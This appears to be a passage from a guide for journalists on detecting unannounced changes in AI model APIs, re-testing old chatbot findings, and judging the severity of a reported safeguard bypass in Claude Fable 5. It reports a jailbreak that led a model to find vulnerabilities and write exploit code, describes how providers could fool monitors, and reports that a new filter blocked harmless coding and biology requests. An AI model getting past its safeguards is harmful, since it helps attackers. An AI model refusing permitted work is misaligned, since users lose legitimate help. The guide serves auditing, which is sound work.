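*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), a method that achieves similar sensitivity from text alone. It uses prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens have nearly equal probabilities.

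The sampling formula explains why such prompts are useful. With two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d* / *T*))

where *d* is its score minus the other token's score and *T* is the temperature. If the scores are tied, *d* is 0 and each token has a probability of 50 percent. Now suppose an update raises the first token's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability barely moves, to 50.2 percent. At a temperature of 0.001, it jumps to 99.995 percent. A tester who used to see both answers will now see only one.

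For most prompts, one token leads clearly, so at low temperature the model gives the same answer before and after a small update, and the tester can't detect the update. To find the exceptions, B3IT sends many short random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer, called border inputs. It then sends each border input 50 times to build a reference. Every later check uses five border inputs and collects three answers to each.

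Here is an invented example with two checks. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's share in the reference and its share in the check. For the first input on Monday, red's share was 0.50 in the reference and 0.67 in the check, and blue's fell from 0.50 to 0.33, so the distance is 0.17.

| Input | Reference (50 answers) | Monday | Distance | Thursday | Distance |
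|---|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | 25 red, 25 blue | red, blue, red | 0.17 | red, red, red | 0.50 |
| 2 | 30 cat, 20 dog | cat, dog, cat | 0.07 | cat, cat, cat | 0.40 |
| 3 | 20 yes, 30 no | no, no, no | 0.40 | yes, yes, yes | 0.60 |
| 4 | 25 up, 25 down | up, down, down | 0.17 | down, down, down | 0.50 |
| 5 | 35 one, 15 two | one, one, two | 0.03 | six, six, six | 1.00 |
| Average | | | 0.17 | | 0.60 |

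On Monday, the third input produced the same answer three times, but this is weak evidence because it would happen a quarter of the time even if two answers were equally likely. The chance of it happening on all five inputs, as it did on Thursday, would be about 1 in 1,000. The fifth input also produced an answer that was not in the reference. The tester should repeat the check over the next few days to see whether the change lasts.

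In a test on altered versions of nine small open models, B3IT had an AUC of 0.90 and cost about $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Model Equality Testing, run at temperature zero, had an AUC of 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

### Accuracy, cost and access

| | Model Equality Testing | Log-probability tracking | B3IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester compares | Text of up to 50 tokens | Log probabilities of the first token | First token of the answer |
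| What the API must allow | Ordinary requests | Log probabilities | Very low temperature and a visible first token |
| New requests per check | 250 | 10 | 15 |
| AUC for small changes | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Cost per check at GPT-4.1 prices | About 16 cents | About 0.02 cents | About 0.03 cents |

The first two scores come from one experiment and the B3IT score from a later one with more models, so the gap between 0.92 and 0.90 means little. The costs exclude the reference sample. All the models in these experiments had nine billion weights or fewer, far fewer than the largest commercial models.

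The two cheap methods don't work on some of the best-known services. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any temperature other than the default, so testers can't run B3IT on them with its original settings. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared providers and found that Anthropic's API also returned no log probabilities in March 2025. When a model's reasoning is hidden, the first visible word may come after hundreds of tokens that the tester can't see. Chauvin and colleagues could not apply B3IT to two endpoints on Amazon's cloud service for this reason.

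Testers of such models, and of most apps, have to compare ordinary text. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) does this using features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. With such features, a tester can see both that the text has changed and how.

### What monitors have found

Chauvin and colleagues tracked log probabilities every hour on 189 endpoints at ten providers, mostly in the second half of 2025. They watched some endpoints longer than others, for a combined 42.8 years of monitoring across all endpoints.

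Anyone who tests an endpoint every hour at the 5 percent level should expect more than 400 false alarms a year, so the researchers used a much stricter rule. They compared each day's responses with the previous day's and counted a change only if *S* was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, and none affected OpenAI's own endpoints.

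An open model may be less stable than many users would expect, because the company that serves it can still change the software, hardware and level of precision. The provider also mattered for the closed model GPT-4o, in which the monitor found a change on Microsoft's Azure but none at OpenAI.

In a second field study, Chauvin and colleagues used B3IT to check 53 inexpensive endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They counted a change as lasting if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. One change matched Together AI's public changelog, which records that the company redirected a small Mistral model to a different, larger one on 29 January 2026. This match shows that the method can find a real change. The other seven had no direct confirmation, although two resembled a redirect that Together AI announced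 for the same DeepSeek model.

In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared providers of the open model Kimi K2. Their monitor sends 800 short requests every few hours, converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their content, and adds up the evidence of change over time. In November 2025, almost every check of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm, while the endpoint of Moonshot, which made the model, triggered none. In a controlled trial, the monitor detected a change of model, software or precision at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

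### The risk of a change within three months

The log-probability results allow a rough estimate of how often a service changes between two tests. Thirty-seven changes in 42.8 endpoint-years is 0.86 a year. If changes occur independently at a constant rate *r*, the probability of at least one in *t* years is

1 − exp(−*rt*)

This probability is 1 − exp(−0.86 × 0.25), or about 19 percent, for three months and 58 percent for a full year. A journalist who repeats a March test in June might start by assuming roughly a one-in-five chance that the endpoint has changed noticeably in between, even if the provider has announced nothing.

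That average hides large differences between providers:

| Provider | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes | Changes a year | Chance of a change in three months at that rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fireworks | 4.1 | 9 | 2.2 | 42% |
| Lambda | 3.2 | 6 | 1.9 | 37% |
| Nebius | 8.2 | 7 | 0.9 | 19% |
| Chutes | 13.0 | 11 | 0.8 | 19% |
| xAI | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 9% |
| OpenAI | 6.9 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All ten providers | 42.8 | 37 | 0.86 | 19% |

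Chutes and Nebius, which serve other companies' open models, account for half the observation time, so the overall average largely reflects how companies of that kind operate. The figures for individual providers are also uncertain. xAI had one change in 2.8 endpoint-years, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2 changes a year. At that upper rate, the chance of a change within three months would be close to 40 percent.

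OpenAI's models could still change, even though no changes were found in 6.9 endpoint-years. Dividing 3 by 6.9, as with trials that find no errors, gives an upper limit of about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year, or at most about a 10 percent chance that an endpoint changes within three months.

Even that limit assumes that OpenAI's 19 endpoints change independently. They may well share software and machines, in which case one update would affect many of them at once. Chauvin and colleagues watched each endpoint for about four months on average. If OpenAI updated them all at once, once a year, a four-month monitor would miss the update about 70 percent of the time. This may help reconcile the result with Facchini's finding that a GPT-4.1 snapshot behaved differently after a year. The strict alarm rule could also have missed small or gradual changes.

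Eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. At that rate, the chance of an endpoint changing within three months would be 45 percent. The endpoints in B3IT were cheap and had suitable border inputs, so they may not be typical. The two studies support the claim that unannounced changes are common, but neither gives a reliable rate for the particular service a journalist is testing.

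### Identifying the model

A tester who has detected a change may want to know whether a different model is answering. Much of the 2026 work on this question concerns relays, companies that sell access to other companies' models and could secretly substitute cheaper ones. An auditor can compare a relay with the model's official API. A tester who has stored reference answers from a provider can use the same methods to compare them with the provider's current answers.

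*KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) identifies models by their answers to questions about obscure numerical facts. The facts must be neither too well known nor too obscure, since every large model can give the height of Mount Everest and none may give a consistent answer for a nameless hill. For a suitable fact, one model gives the same figure every time, perhaps a wrong one, while other models give different figures. The method keeps questions that a model answers consistently even when its instructions and settings vary, then counts how often the suspect service gives a different answer. Claude Opus 4.6 differed from its own earlier answers 4.3 percent of the time, while a service sold as Opus 4.6 on one relay differed from them 47.9 percent of the time.

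The method detected all 155 substitutions in a trial with 16 models and produced no false positives in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about 67 cents. On six relay platforms, the method flagged 7 of 28 endpoints, six of which were advertised as Claude models.

Fang and colleagues also showed why the choice of method depends on what the test is for. They changed the system prompt, the temperature and the background documents while keeping the model the same. Their own method raised no alarms in 30 trials, while Model Equality Testing raised 29. Those 29 alarms are serious errors for an auditor who wants to accuse a relay of fraud, but useful warnings for a tester who wants to know whether answers are still comparable with those from March, because a new system prompt can change the answers as much as a new model can.

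A cheaper approach is to ask a model to pick a number, a letter or a colour from a list at random, because each model favours certain options. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, compared these preferences using 250 requests spread over five such questions. The method usually distinguished 16 models from one another, including some from the same family, and an audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents on the four models for which they calculated the cost. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) likewise uses single-token answers to trivial prompts. But Miao and colleagues found that minor configuration changes could trigger an alarm for some models, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the relay has substituted another model.

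These methods could help detect redirects such as Google's replacement of gemini-3.7-flash with gemini-3.8-flash. A tester who had stored answers from the older model could check whether the old name still led to that model, without relying on the served-model string. The methods are less suited to detecting small changes to the same model, which log-probability tracking and B3IT do best. A tester could run one of those two continuously where the API allows it, and use the slower identity test if it signals a change.

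### Evasion and hardware proof

All these checks rely on the provider treating test requests like any others. Cai and colleagues considered how a dishonest provider could evade detection. It could recognise familiar test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. It could use a cheaper model for only a fraction of requests, which weakens the evidence. Or it could stop returning the information that a test needs.

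A provider could easily recognise a request consisting of the letter "x" and treat it differently. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that special treatment could create inconsistencies elsewhere and that getting caught would do more damage than an undisclosed update. This argument is reasonable for a large company with a reputation to protect, but weaker for an anonymous relay.

A provider can also obstruct monitoring without meaning to. On 24 September 2025, between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter. Monitors that relied on one-token checks through OpenRouter would have stopped working, though testers could have switched to OpenAI's own API, which still accepted one-token requests. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was targeting monitors.

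Later work describes more deliberate tricks. According to *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026), a provider could train a weak model to imitate the telltale habits of a stronger one. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) warns that a relay could switch models partway through a conversation and hide the switch by keeping the first model's text in the history. Evasion is harder when the test questions are secret, regularly replaced, and similar to ordinary requests. KBF can generate new questions for each audit.

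Cai and colleagues found that software checks worked poorly even when no one tried to evade them. Classifiers trained to tell a model's text from that of its quantized version were right about 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. Asking a model for its name did not help either, since a quantized model gives the same name and a system prompt can make a model claim to be another one. Model Equality Testing detected 8-bit versions of smaller models less than 20 percent of the time. Gao and colleagues had reported much better results against 8-bit weights, so testers should measure a method's power on a model like theirs instead of relying on a published average.

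The monitoring results show that averaging many responses from one endpoint reduces natural fluctuations in log probabilities enough to reveal quite small changes over time. A later version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" and concludes that these fluctuations defeat the use of log probabilities. That second conclusion looks too sweeping, but the paper's pessimism seems justified for the harder task of proving that a distrusted company runs a particular set of weights, because the company's hardware and software may differ from the auditor's and it may be trying to cheat.

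Cai and colleagues propose hardware attestation as a stronger check. The provider would run the model in a trusted execution environment, an area of the machine that the rest of the system can't read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware produces a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, which an outsider can trace to the chip's manufacturer. If the provider also included the weights in the measurement and published the expected value, a tester could compare the two before sending a prompt. A different value would reveal a change, however small its effect on the answers. Purely mathematical proofs could provide similar assurance, but Chauvin and colleagues note that one such system takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights.

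Attestation requires the provider's cooperation. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document an attestation service for their models and that Google does not offer one through its Gemini API, although suitable NVIDIA chips exist. The paper suggests that providers could adapt existing technology within two or three years if a regulator required it. Even then, a router, safety filter or system prompt outside the protected area could change without altering the signed value.

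### Interpreting an alarm

An alarm shows that the outputs differ, but not which component caused the difference. One of the 37 suspected changes, on a small model at Chutes, altered the returned tokens but not their probabilities, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. The provider Parasail confirmed that another alarm from Leshin and colleagues' monitor coincided with a move to different hardware, but new weights could have triggered the same kind of alarm.

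The alarm also doesn't show whether the behaviour under test has changed. Gao and colleagues compared the statistical distance between endpoints with the difference in their scores on a programming test. The correlation was only moderate, and some pairs of endpoints produced very different code but failed equally often. A journalist whose monitor sounds in May therefore can't write that the chatbot's advice about deadlines has improved or worsened. The alarm is a reason to ask the chatbot the deadline questions again and to keep the answers from before and after that date separate.

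### Interpreting silence

If a monitor raises no alarm, the tester has evidence only that one endpoint's answers to a few prompts stayed much the same. A filter that reacts to questions about elections would not act on the prompt "x". Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguards applied only to requests about developing language models, so a first-token monitor would probably have missed them. Such a monitor can also miss a change that makes answers shorter, since the first word may stay the same.

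An API monitor can't detect changes in the app either, such as the fault in Claude Code's resumed sessions. A tester who is worried about changes to the app or a filter should ask questions on the relevant subject through the public interface, save the answers, and compare them with later answers.

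## Repeat an old finding and judge whether it still works

A journalist who reported in March that a chatbot gave voters the wrong registration deadline may want to know in June whether it still does. A monitor can't show that, so the journalist has to re-test the chatbot.

### When the error does not appear

If the journalist runs 20 fresh sessions in June and gets the right deadline every time, the provider may have fixed the fault or replaced the model. If it replaced the model, the old one could still be giving wrong answers on another company's servers. The error may also still occur but not have come up in those 20 sessions.

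If the error was always rare, it could be absent from the re-test by chance alone. It may also depend on conditions that the re-test did not recreate. In the earlier test grid, most of the errors occurred in continued sessions in the app, so someone who repeated only the fresh sessions could easily have seen none.

A repair may also cover only the published question. If the March article quoted a question about one town, the provider could correct that answer and leave the same fault in place for every other town. The journalist can check for this by keeping some of the March questions out of the article and asking them again in June. If the model now answers the published question correctly but still gets the unpublished ones wrong, the provider has probably fixed only the published example.

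The test itself can also stop working. The June answers might contain dates in a format that the journalist's script doesn't recognise. To confirm that the script can detect the error, the journalist can run a few of the saved wrong answers from March through it and check that it still flags them. The journalist should also check whether the official deadline has changed.

### How many clean trials are enough

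A clean trial is one in which the behaviour doesn't occur. If the chatbot used to give a wrong deadline 40 percent of the time and nothing has changed, each trial has a 60 percent chance of being clean, and six clean trials in a row have a probability of 0.6⁶, or about 4.7 percent. Six trials are therefore enough to expect at least one error with 95 percent probability. For any old rate *p*, the number needed is

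*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

rounded up. For 99 percent probability, 0.01 replaces 0.05.

| Old rate | Trials for a 95% chance of at least one occurrence | Trials for a 99% chance |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% | 6 | 10 |
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |

These numbers assume independent trials and a known old rate, which testers rarely have. If the March test found 2 errors in 20 sessions, the best estimate of the rate is 10 percent, and the table gives 29 trials. But the exact 95 percent interval runs from about 1 to 32 percent, so the number of trials needed could be anywhere from 8 at the highest rate to about 240 at the lowest.

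Planning for 240 trials is very cautious, because an error rate that low would seldom have produced two errors in 20 sessions. Fisher's exact test is a reasonable compromise because it allows for uncertainty in both samples. After 2 errors in 20, it takes 68 clean trials to bring the *p*-value below 0.05. With the 29 from the table, the *p*-value would be about 0.16.

Published findings need extra caution because people tend to publish their most striking results. If the journalist tested 15 chatbots and wrote about the worst one, its March error rate was probably somewhat inflated by bad luck. That chatbot would then tend to do better in June even if it had not changed.

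Some reports don't say how often the flaw appeared. If a tester published one transcript without saying how many attempts it took, nobody can work out how many trials without the flaw would be enough to conclude that it no longer occurs. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that flaw reports state how often the undesirable output appears for relevant prompts.

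Even when the old error rate is known, the chance of a repair after 29 clean trials depends on how likely a repair was beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95 percent. If the old rate was 10 percent and the journalist initially gave a full repair and no change each a 50 percent chance, 29 clean trials would raise the chance of a full repair to about 95 percent. If the journalist had initially given a full repair a 10 percent chance, the same trials would raise it to about 70 percent. The provider may also have reduced the error without eliminating it. An error rate of 2 percent would produce 29 clean trials more than half the time.

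### When the error appears again

A repeated test may produce the same error for a different reason. For example, a model might give a wrong date in March because its training data is outdated. The provider might then add web search to fix this, but the model could give the same wrong date in June because the search returned last year's page.

The June answer also doesn't show that the error lasted throughout the spring. A provider can repair a fault and then bring it back by accident, as xAI did when a code update restored old instructions to Grok. The journalist can write that the chatbot gave the wrong deadline in March and again in June. To write that the company left the error in place for three months, they would need tests from the months between or an admission from the company.

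### One snapshot, a year apart

Facchini ran the same audit on three dates, which shows how some parts of a finding can last while others change. Language models acted as a venture capital investor. Each prompt contained a short startup pitch and the founder's name and university, and the model decided whether to invest and how many euros to put in. The names suggested a gender and one of six origins. Half of the founders had attended an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) and half a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). One run covered 216 founder profiles 25 times each, or 5,400 requests. The three studies used 248,400 requests from September 2025 to October 2026.

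The first study tested whether an audit of the GPT-4.1 snapshot was still accurate a year later. In September 2025 the model gave founders from elite universities 16,950 euros more on average than other founders. By September 2026 this premium had fallen to 12,966 euros, and its Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37. A premium for French names over White American ones disappeared, and the penalties for having studied in China or Britain instead of the United States shrank by 60 and 79 percent, respectively.

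Whether these changes exceed chance depends on what counts as one observation. If each request counts, the fall in the elite premium is significant, with a *p*-value of 0.029 after correction for testing nine effects. But each run used only 36 names, with 150 requests per name, and asking about the same founder 150 times provides little evidence about founders with other names. When Facchini treated each name as one observation, the corrected *p*-value rose to 0.585, and none of the nine effects had changed significantly.

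In a joint test, however, also at the level of names, the nine changes together were larger than chance would usually produce (*p* = 0.005). The overall pattern had probably changed, but the data can't reliably show which effects were responsible.

This evidence is good but not conclusive. Facchini settled on the hypothesis after collecting both sets of data, which makes a low *p*-value less convincing than in a test planned in advance. Each date also had only one run, so ordinary variation between days may have contributed. A repeat in October 2026 makes that explanation less likely. The elite premium was 0.38, almost the same as five weeks earlier, and no effect had changed detectably. The change over a year was at least four times the change over those five weeks for four of the nine effects, including the elite premium, but less than twice as large for three others.

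A change that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove stability either. Facchini checked for stability with equivalence tests, which show whether the data can rule out a change of a given size. The tests ruled out a change of 0.20 or more in *d* for five effects, including the elite premium, but could not rule out a change of 0.10 for any of them. An auditor could therefore write that the elite premium had not changed drastically, but not that it had stayed the same. OpenAI plans to shut this snapshot down on 14 January 2027, after which outsiders won't be able to repeat the test.

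### Successors and other pitches

The second study compared the four models from 2025 with the newer ones that replaced them. The elite premium was positive for every old model and every successor, but its size differed:

| Provider | Premium, old model | Premium, successor | *d*, old model | *d*, successor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
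| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. Mistral's premium fell in euros, but its *d* more than doubled because the newer model's amounts varied much less from one answer to the next. An auditor who re-tests a finding has to use the original measure, and it helps to report the raw amounts too.

DeepSeek's bias also shifted from how much money founders received toward which founders were funded. The old model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and those it funded received 30,435 euros more than other funded founders. In the new model, the gap in funding decisions rose to 33 points, while the gap in amounts fell to 9,403 euros. Someone who re-tested only the amounts would have reported that the bias had shrunk by more than two thirds.

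The nine effects taken together differed significantly between the old model and its successor in all four pairs. For the elite premium alone, only DeepSeek's change remained significant after correction for all 36 comparisons. Facchini measured both models on the same day only for OpenAI's pair. The other three comparisons combine a change of model with a year's delay.

The October repeats covered five models whose names had not changed since September. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek's V4 and Mistral's model showed no detectable change. For Claude Fable 5.1, *d* rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and the premium roughly doubled, from about €37,000 to €71,000. This change was significant even at the level of names. The speed of Anthropic's service varied unusually during the October run, with the first fifth of the repetitions taking 48 minutes and the rest taking 18. Facchini can't say whether the result reflects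 a lasting change in the model's answers or only a difference between the two runs.

GPT-5.6 Sol's *d* halved over the same five weeks, from 0.34 to 0.17. But it had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run, so Facchini attributes the fall to instability in the model, not to an update. A tester who had run half as many requests on each date might have mistaken this instability for a large change.

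The third study tested whether the bias depended on the original pitch, which was for a language-learning tool. Six models judged that pitch and five others, in fields such as accounting software and physiotherapy. The elite premium was significant after correction in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini had fixed the predicted direction before collecting the data, so this result is stronger evidence than the earlier comparisons.

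For each of the other five models, the premium varied with the pitch, and the largest was 1.6 to 2.7 times the smallest. The pitches always ran in the same order, so some of this variation may reflect the time of the request. Still, it was larger than the difference GPT-4.1 showed after a year. Someone who re-tested a model with a slightly different pitch could easily have mistaken the effect of the new wording for a change in the model.

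The elite premium kept the same sign in all 16 runs with the original pitch, while *d* ranged from 0.17 to 0.88. Facchini concludes that the whole class of models shares the bias, but that an audit result is specific to its date. This fits the direction and size of this effect well. It may not fit a fault that only one model has, such as giving the wrong deadline for one town.

### The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

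Facchini could repeat the audit because the questions were harmless and the models were available. A finding about a weakness in a safeguard is harder to repeat, because outsiders often don't know the method and the provider has good reason to change the service as soon as it learns of the weakness.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Within days, researchers at Amazon reported a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June,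 and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter trained to block the reported behaviour.

What an outsider could say about the weakness depended on the date:

| Date in 2026 | Access to Fable 5 | What an outsider could say |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Public | Anyone who had the method could test it; others had no independent evidence |
| 12–30 June | None | Customers could not exploit the weakness because they could not use the model |
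| From 1 July | Anthropic's own platforms, then other cloud services | Anthropic reported that the filter blocked the method in over 99% of cases |
| 29 July | Public | An outside search had found no way to bypass the safeguards broadly, but had not settled whether the original method still worked |

The suspension stopped people from using the weakness but did not repair it. If Anthropic had restored the service on 20 June with its old filters, the method would presumably have worked again. No outsider could check this at the time, and The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* noted that nobody had confirmed that the weakness existed or how severe it was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of its concern, although the company had reviewed a report that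 it believed was the basis for the order.

After the return, the figure of over 99 percent came from Anthropic, which had made the repair itself. Its announcement doesn't include the number of attempts behind the figure or how well the filter handles variations on the method. If 1 percent of attempts still got through and each was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But Anthropic says the answers that get through in these rare cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, so an outsider would have to decide what counts as a success before testing. Anthropic also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

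FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, ran the search published in July. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes 1,500 attacks, assembled from publicly documented techniques, on each of four models. FAR.AI looked for universal bypasses, which it defined as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, and found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A narrow bypass like the one in the Amazon report would not have met this definition.

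The result had limits even for universal bypasses. Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that a universal bypass of GPT-5.6 Sol had produced help with cyberattacks. One search can therefore find nothing while another succeeds against the same model.

The new filter affected other findings too. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and that Opus 4.8 would answer those requests instead of Fable 5. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some users found coding tasks more restricted and basic biology questions blocked. Someone who measured Fable 5's coding on 10 June and again on 2 July might have partly measured Opus 4.8 the second time.

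### The dispute over severity

Anthropic considered the bypass minor. It had set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it said the method had only got past this margin. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it listed, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration code.

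The government judged the risk differently, reasoning that if US researchers could bypass the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the bypass would give adversaries anything they couldn't get from another model. More than 100 security experts and technology executives made this point in an open letter, arguing that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were good, but not uniquely good, at finding software flaws.

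Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, criticised both the suspension and the repair. Anthropic had shown her the report, and in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. She considered the reported behaviour ordinary defensive work that nobody could meaningfully fix, and warned that trying to would only weaken the model for defenders. After Fable 5 returned, she argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the repair had weakened it in this way. Anthropic's admission about false alarms supports that argument, but doesn't contradict the company's claim to have blocked the specific method.

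Moussouris's agreement with Anthropic about severity carries some weight because she had read the report, while most of the letter's other signatories apparently had not. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that AI companies grade such reports themselves and have a reputational reason to understate their severity. But anyone with the report could check Anthropic's main claim by giving the same material to other models. If the claim holds, the outputs in the report gave attackers nothing new, though a more determined user of the method might still have obtained something worse.

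Severity can also change while a model's behaviour stays the same. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale that rates a bypass by how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to discover. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If a bypass had led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else could, it would have rated as severe. The same bypass would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Publishing a bypass can raise its rating, because attackers can obtain a public method more easily than a confidential one.

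The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, released a similar scale in November. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the scale's baseline also moves as other tools improve. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then. Under either system, anyone re-testing an old bypass also has to test current alternatives before saying how serious the bypass is now.

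### What "exploitable now" means

A claim that a weakness is exploitable now needs to include a date, an interface, an account type, a success rate and a measure of effort. Without these, two people can test the weakness correctly and disagree about whether it still works.

For ordinary software, a version number can often replace the test date. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* has a field for the version the reporter tested. A model identifier is less informative. Fable 5's filter changed on 1 July, for example, while its name and weights stayed the same. Anthropic says its filters may change again, so a test from July is weak evidence of how the model will behave in December.

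The interface and account also matter. A bypass that works through an API, or for an organisation with access to Mythos 5, may fail for ordinary users of Fable 5 in the app.

A success rate also needs to be reported with the number of attempts it covers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a December 2026 tracker from the security company Gray Swan, in which attackers hid malicious instructions in a model's input. Within 15 attacks, they compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 percent of the time. If every attack on the Nvidia model had the same independent chance of success, each would succeed about 17 percent of the time, so leaving out the number of attempts would make the model look far easier to compromise than it was.

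The effort an attack takes matters most, because someone with enough time can exploit almost any model. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, that every frontier model remained vulnerable, but that the time needed to get past some models' safeguards rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. FAR.AI measured effort in money and found that a universal bypass cost about $58 to find for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its search on Fable 5 had cost more than $14,200 without success.

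Those figures measure the work of finding a method. Someone who receives a working method from a colleague or a public post may need only a few minutes to use it, so a tester should report the two kinds of effort separately. Outsiders may also struggle to collect enough attempts, because trying to obtain harmful output violates providers' usage policies and they could lose their accounts.

### Why a repaired finding is still useful

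A finding that the chatbot gave voters a wrong deadline in March is still true after the error is fixed. A later test can show roughly when the error stopped.

A journalist can also rerun the old test after each major update to see whether the error has returned, or put the same questions to a successor model. In Facchini's audit, the elite premium persisted after the old models were retired. A finding about a retired model was therefore a good reason to examine its replacement, though it would have been a poor estimate of how biased the replacement was.

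Old findings about safeguard weaknesses can also show how quickly companies respond, but outsiders often can't see these findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic forbids participants in its reward programme for weaknesses involving chemical, biological and similar weapons from disclosing even resolved findings without its consent. OpenAI's programme has similar secrecy terms. Anthropic's newer programme for bypasses of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards requires no secrecy agreement and lets researchers publish once they have coordinated the timing with the company.

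Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that all such programmes let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed waiting period, while keeping the full prompts and harmful answers confidential. They also want an independent organisation to publish how many bypasses researchers find in each model, how severe they are and how long the repairs take. Outsiders could then compare companies' records without learning how to repeat the attacks.

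## Decide what can be said about the cause

Suppose a chatbot gives wrong registration deadlines in 8 of 20 sessions in March and 1 of 20 in June, as in the earlier example, and its provider released a new model in May. Chance is a poor explanation for the drop, but running more sessions on each date would not be enough to show that the new model caused it.

### Different systems with the same answers

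Very different services could produce the earlier probabilities of 0.73 for the right deadline and 0.27 for the wrong one:

| Service | What happens inside | Right deadline |
|---|---|---:|
| A | The weights give the two deadlines scores of 2 and 1, and the temperature is 1 | 73% |
| B | The weights give them scores of 2 and 0, and the temperature is 2 | 73% |
| C | The weights favour the right deadline by 90 to 10, but other software raises the wrong one's score by 0.99 and lowers the right one's by 0.21 | 73% |
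| D | A router sends 73% of requests to a model that is always right and the rest to one that is always wrong | 73% |

However many fresh sessions the journalist ran, the error rate would come out at about 27 percent for all four.

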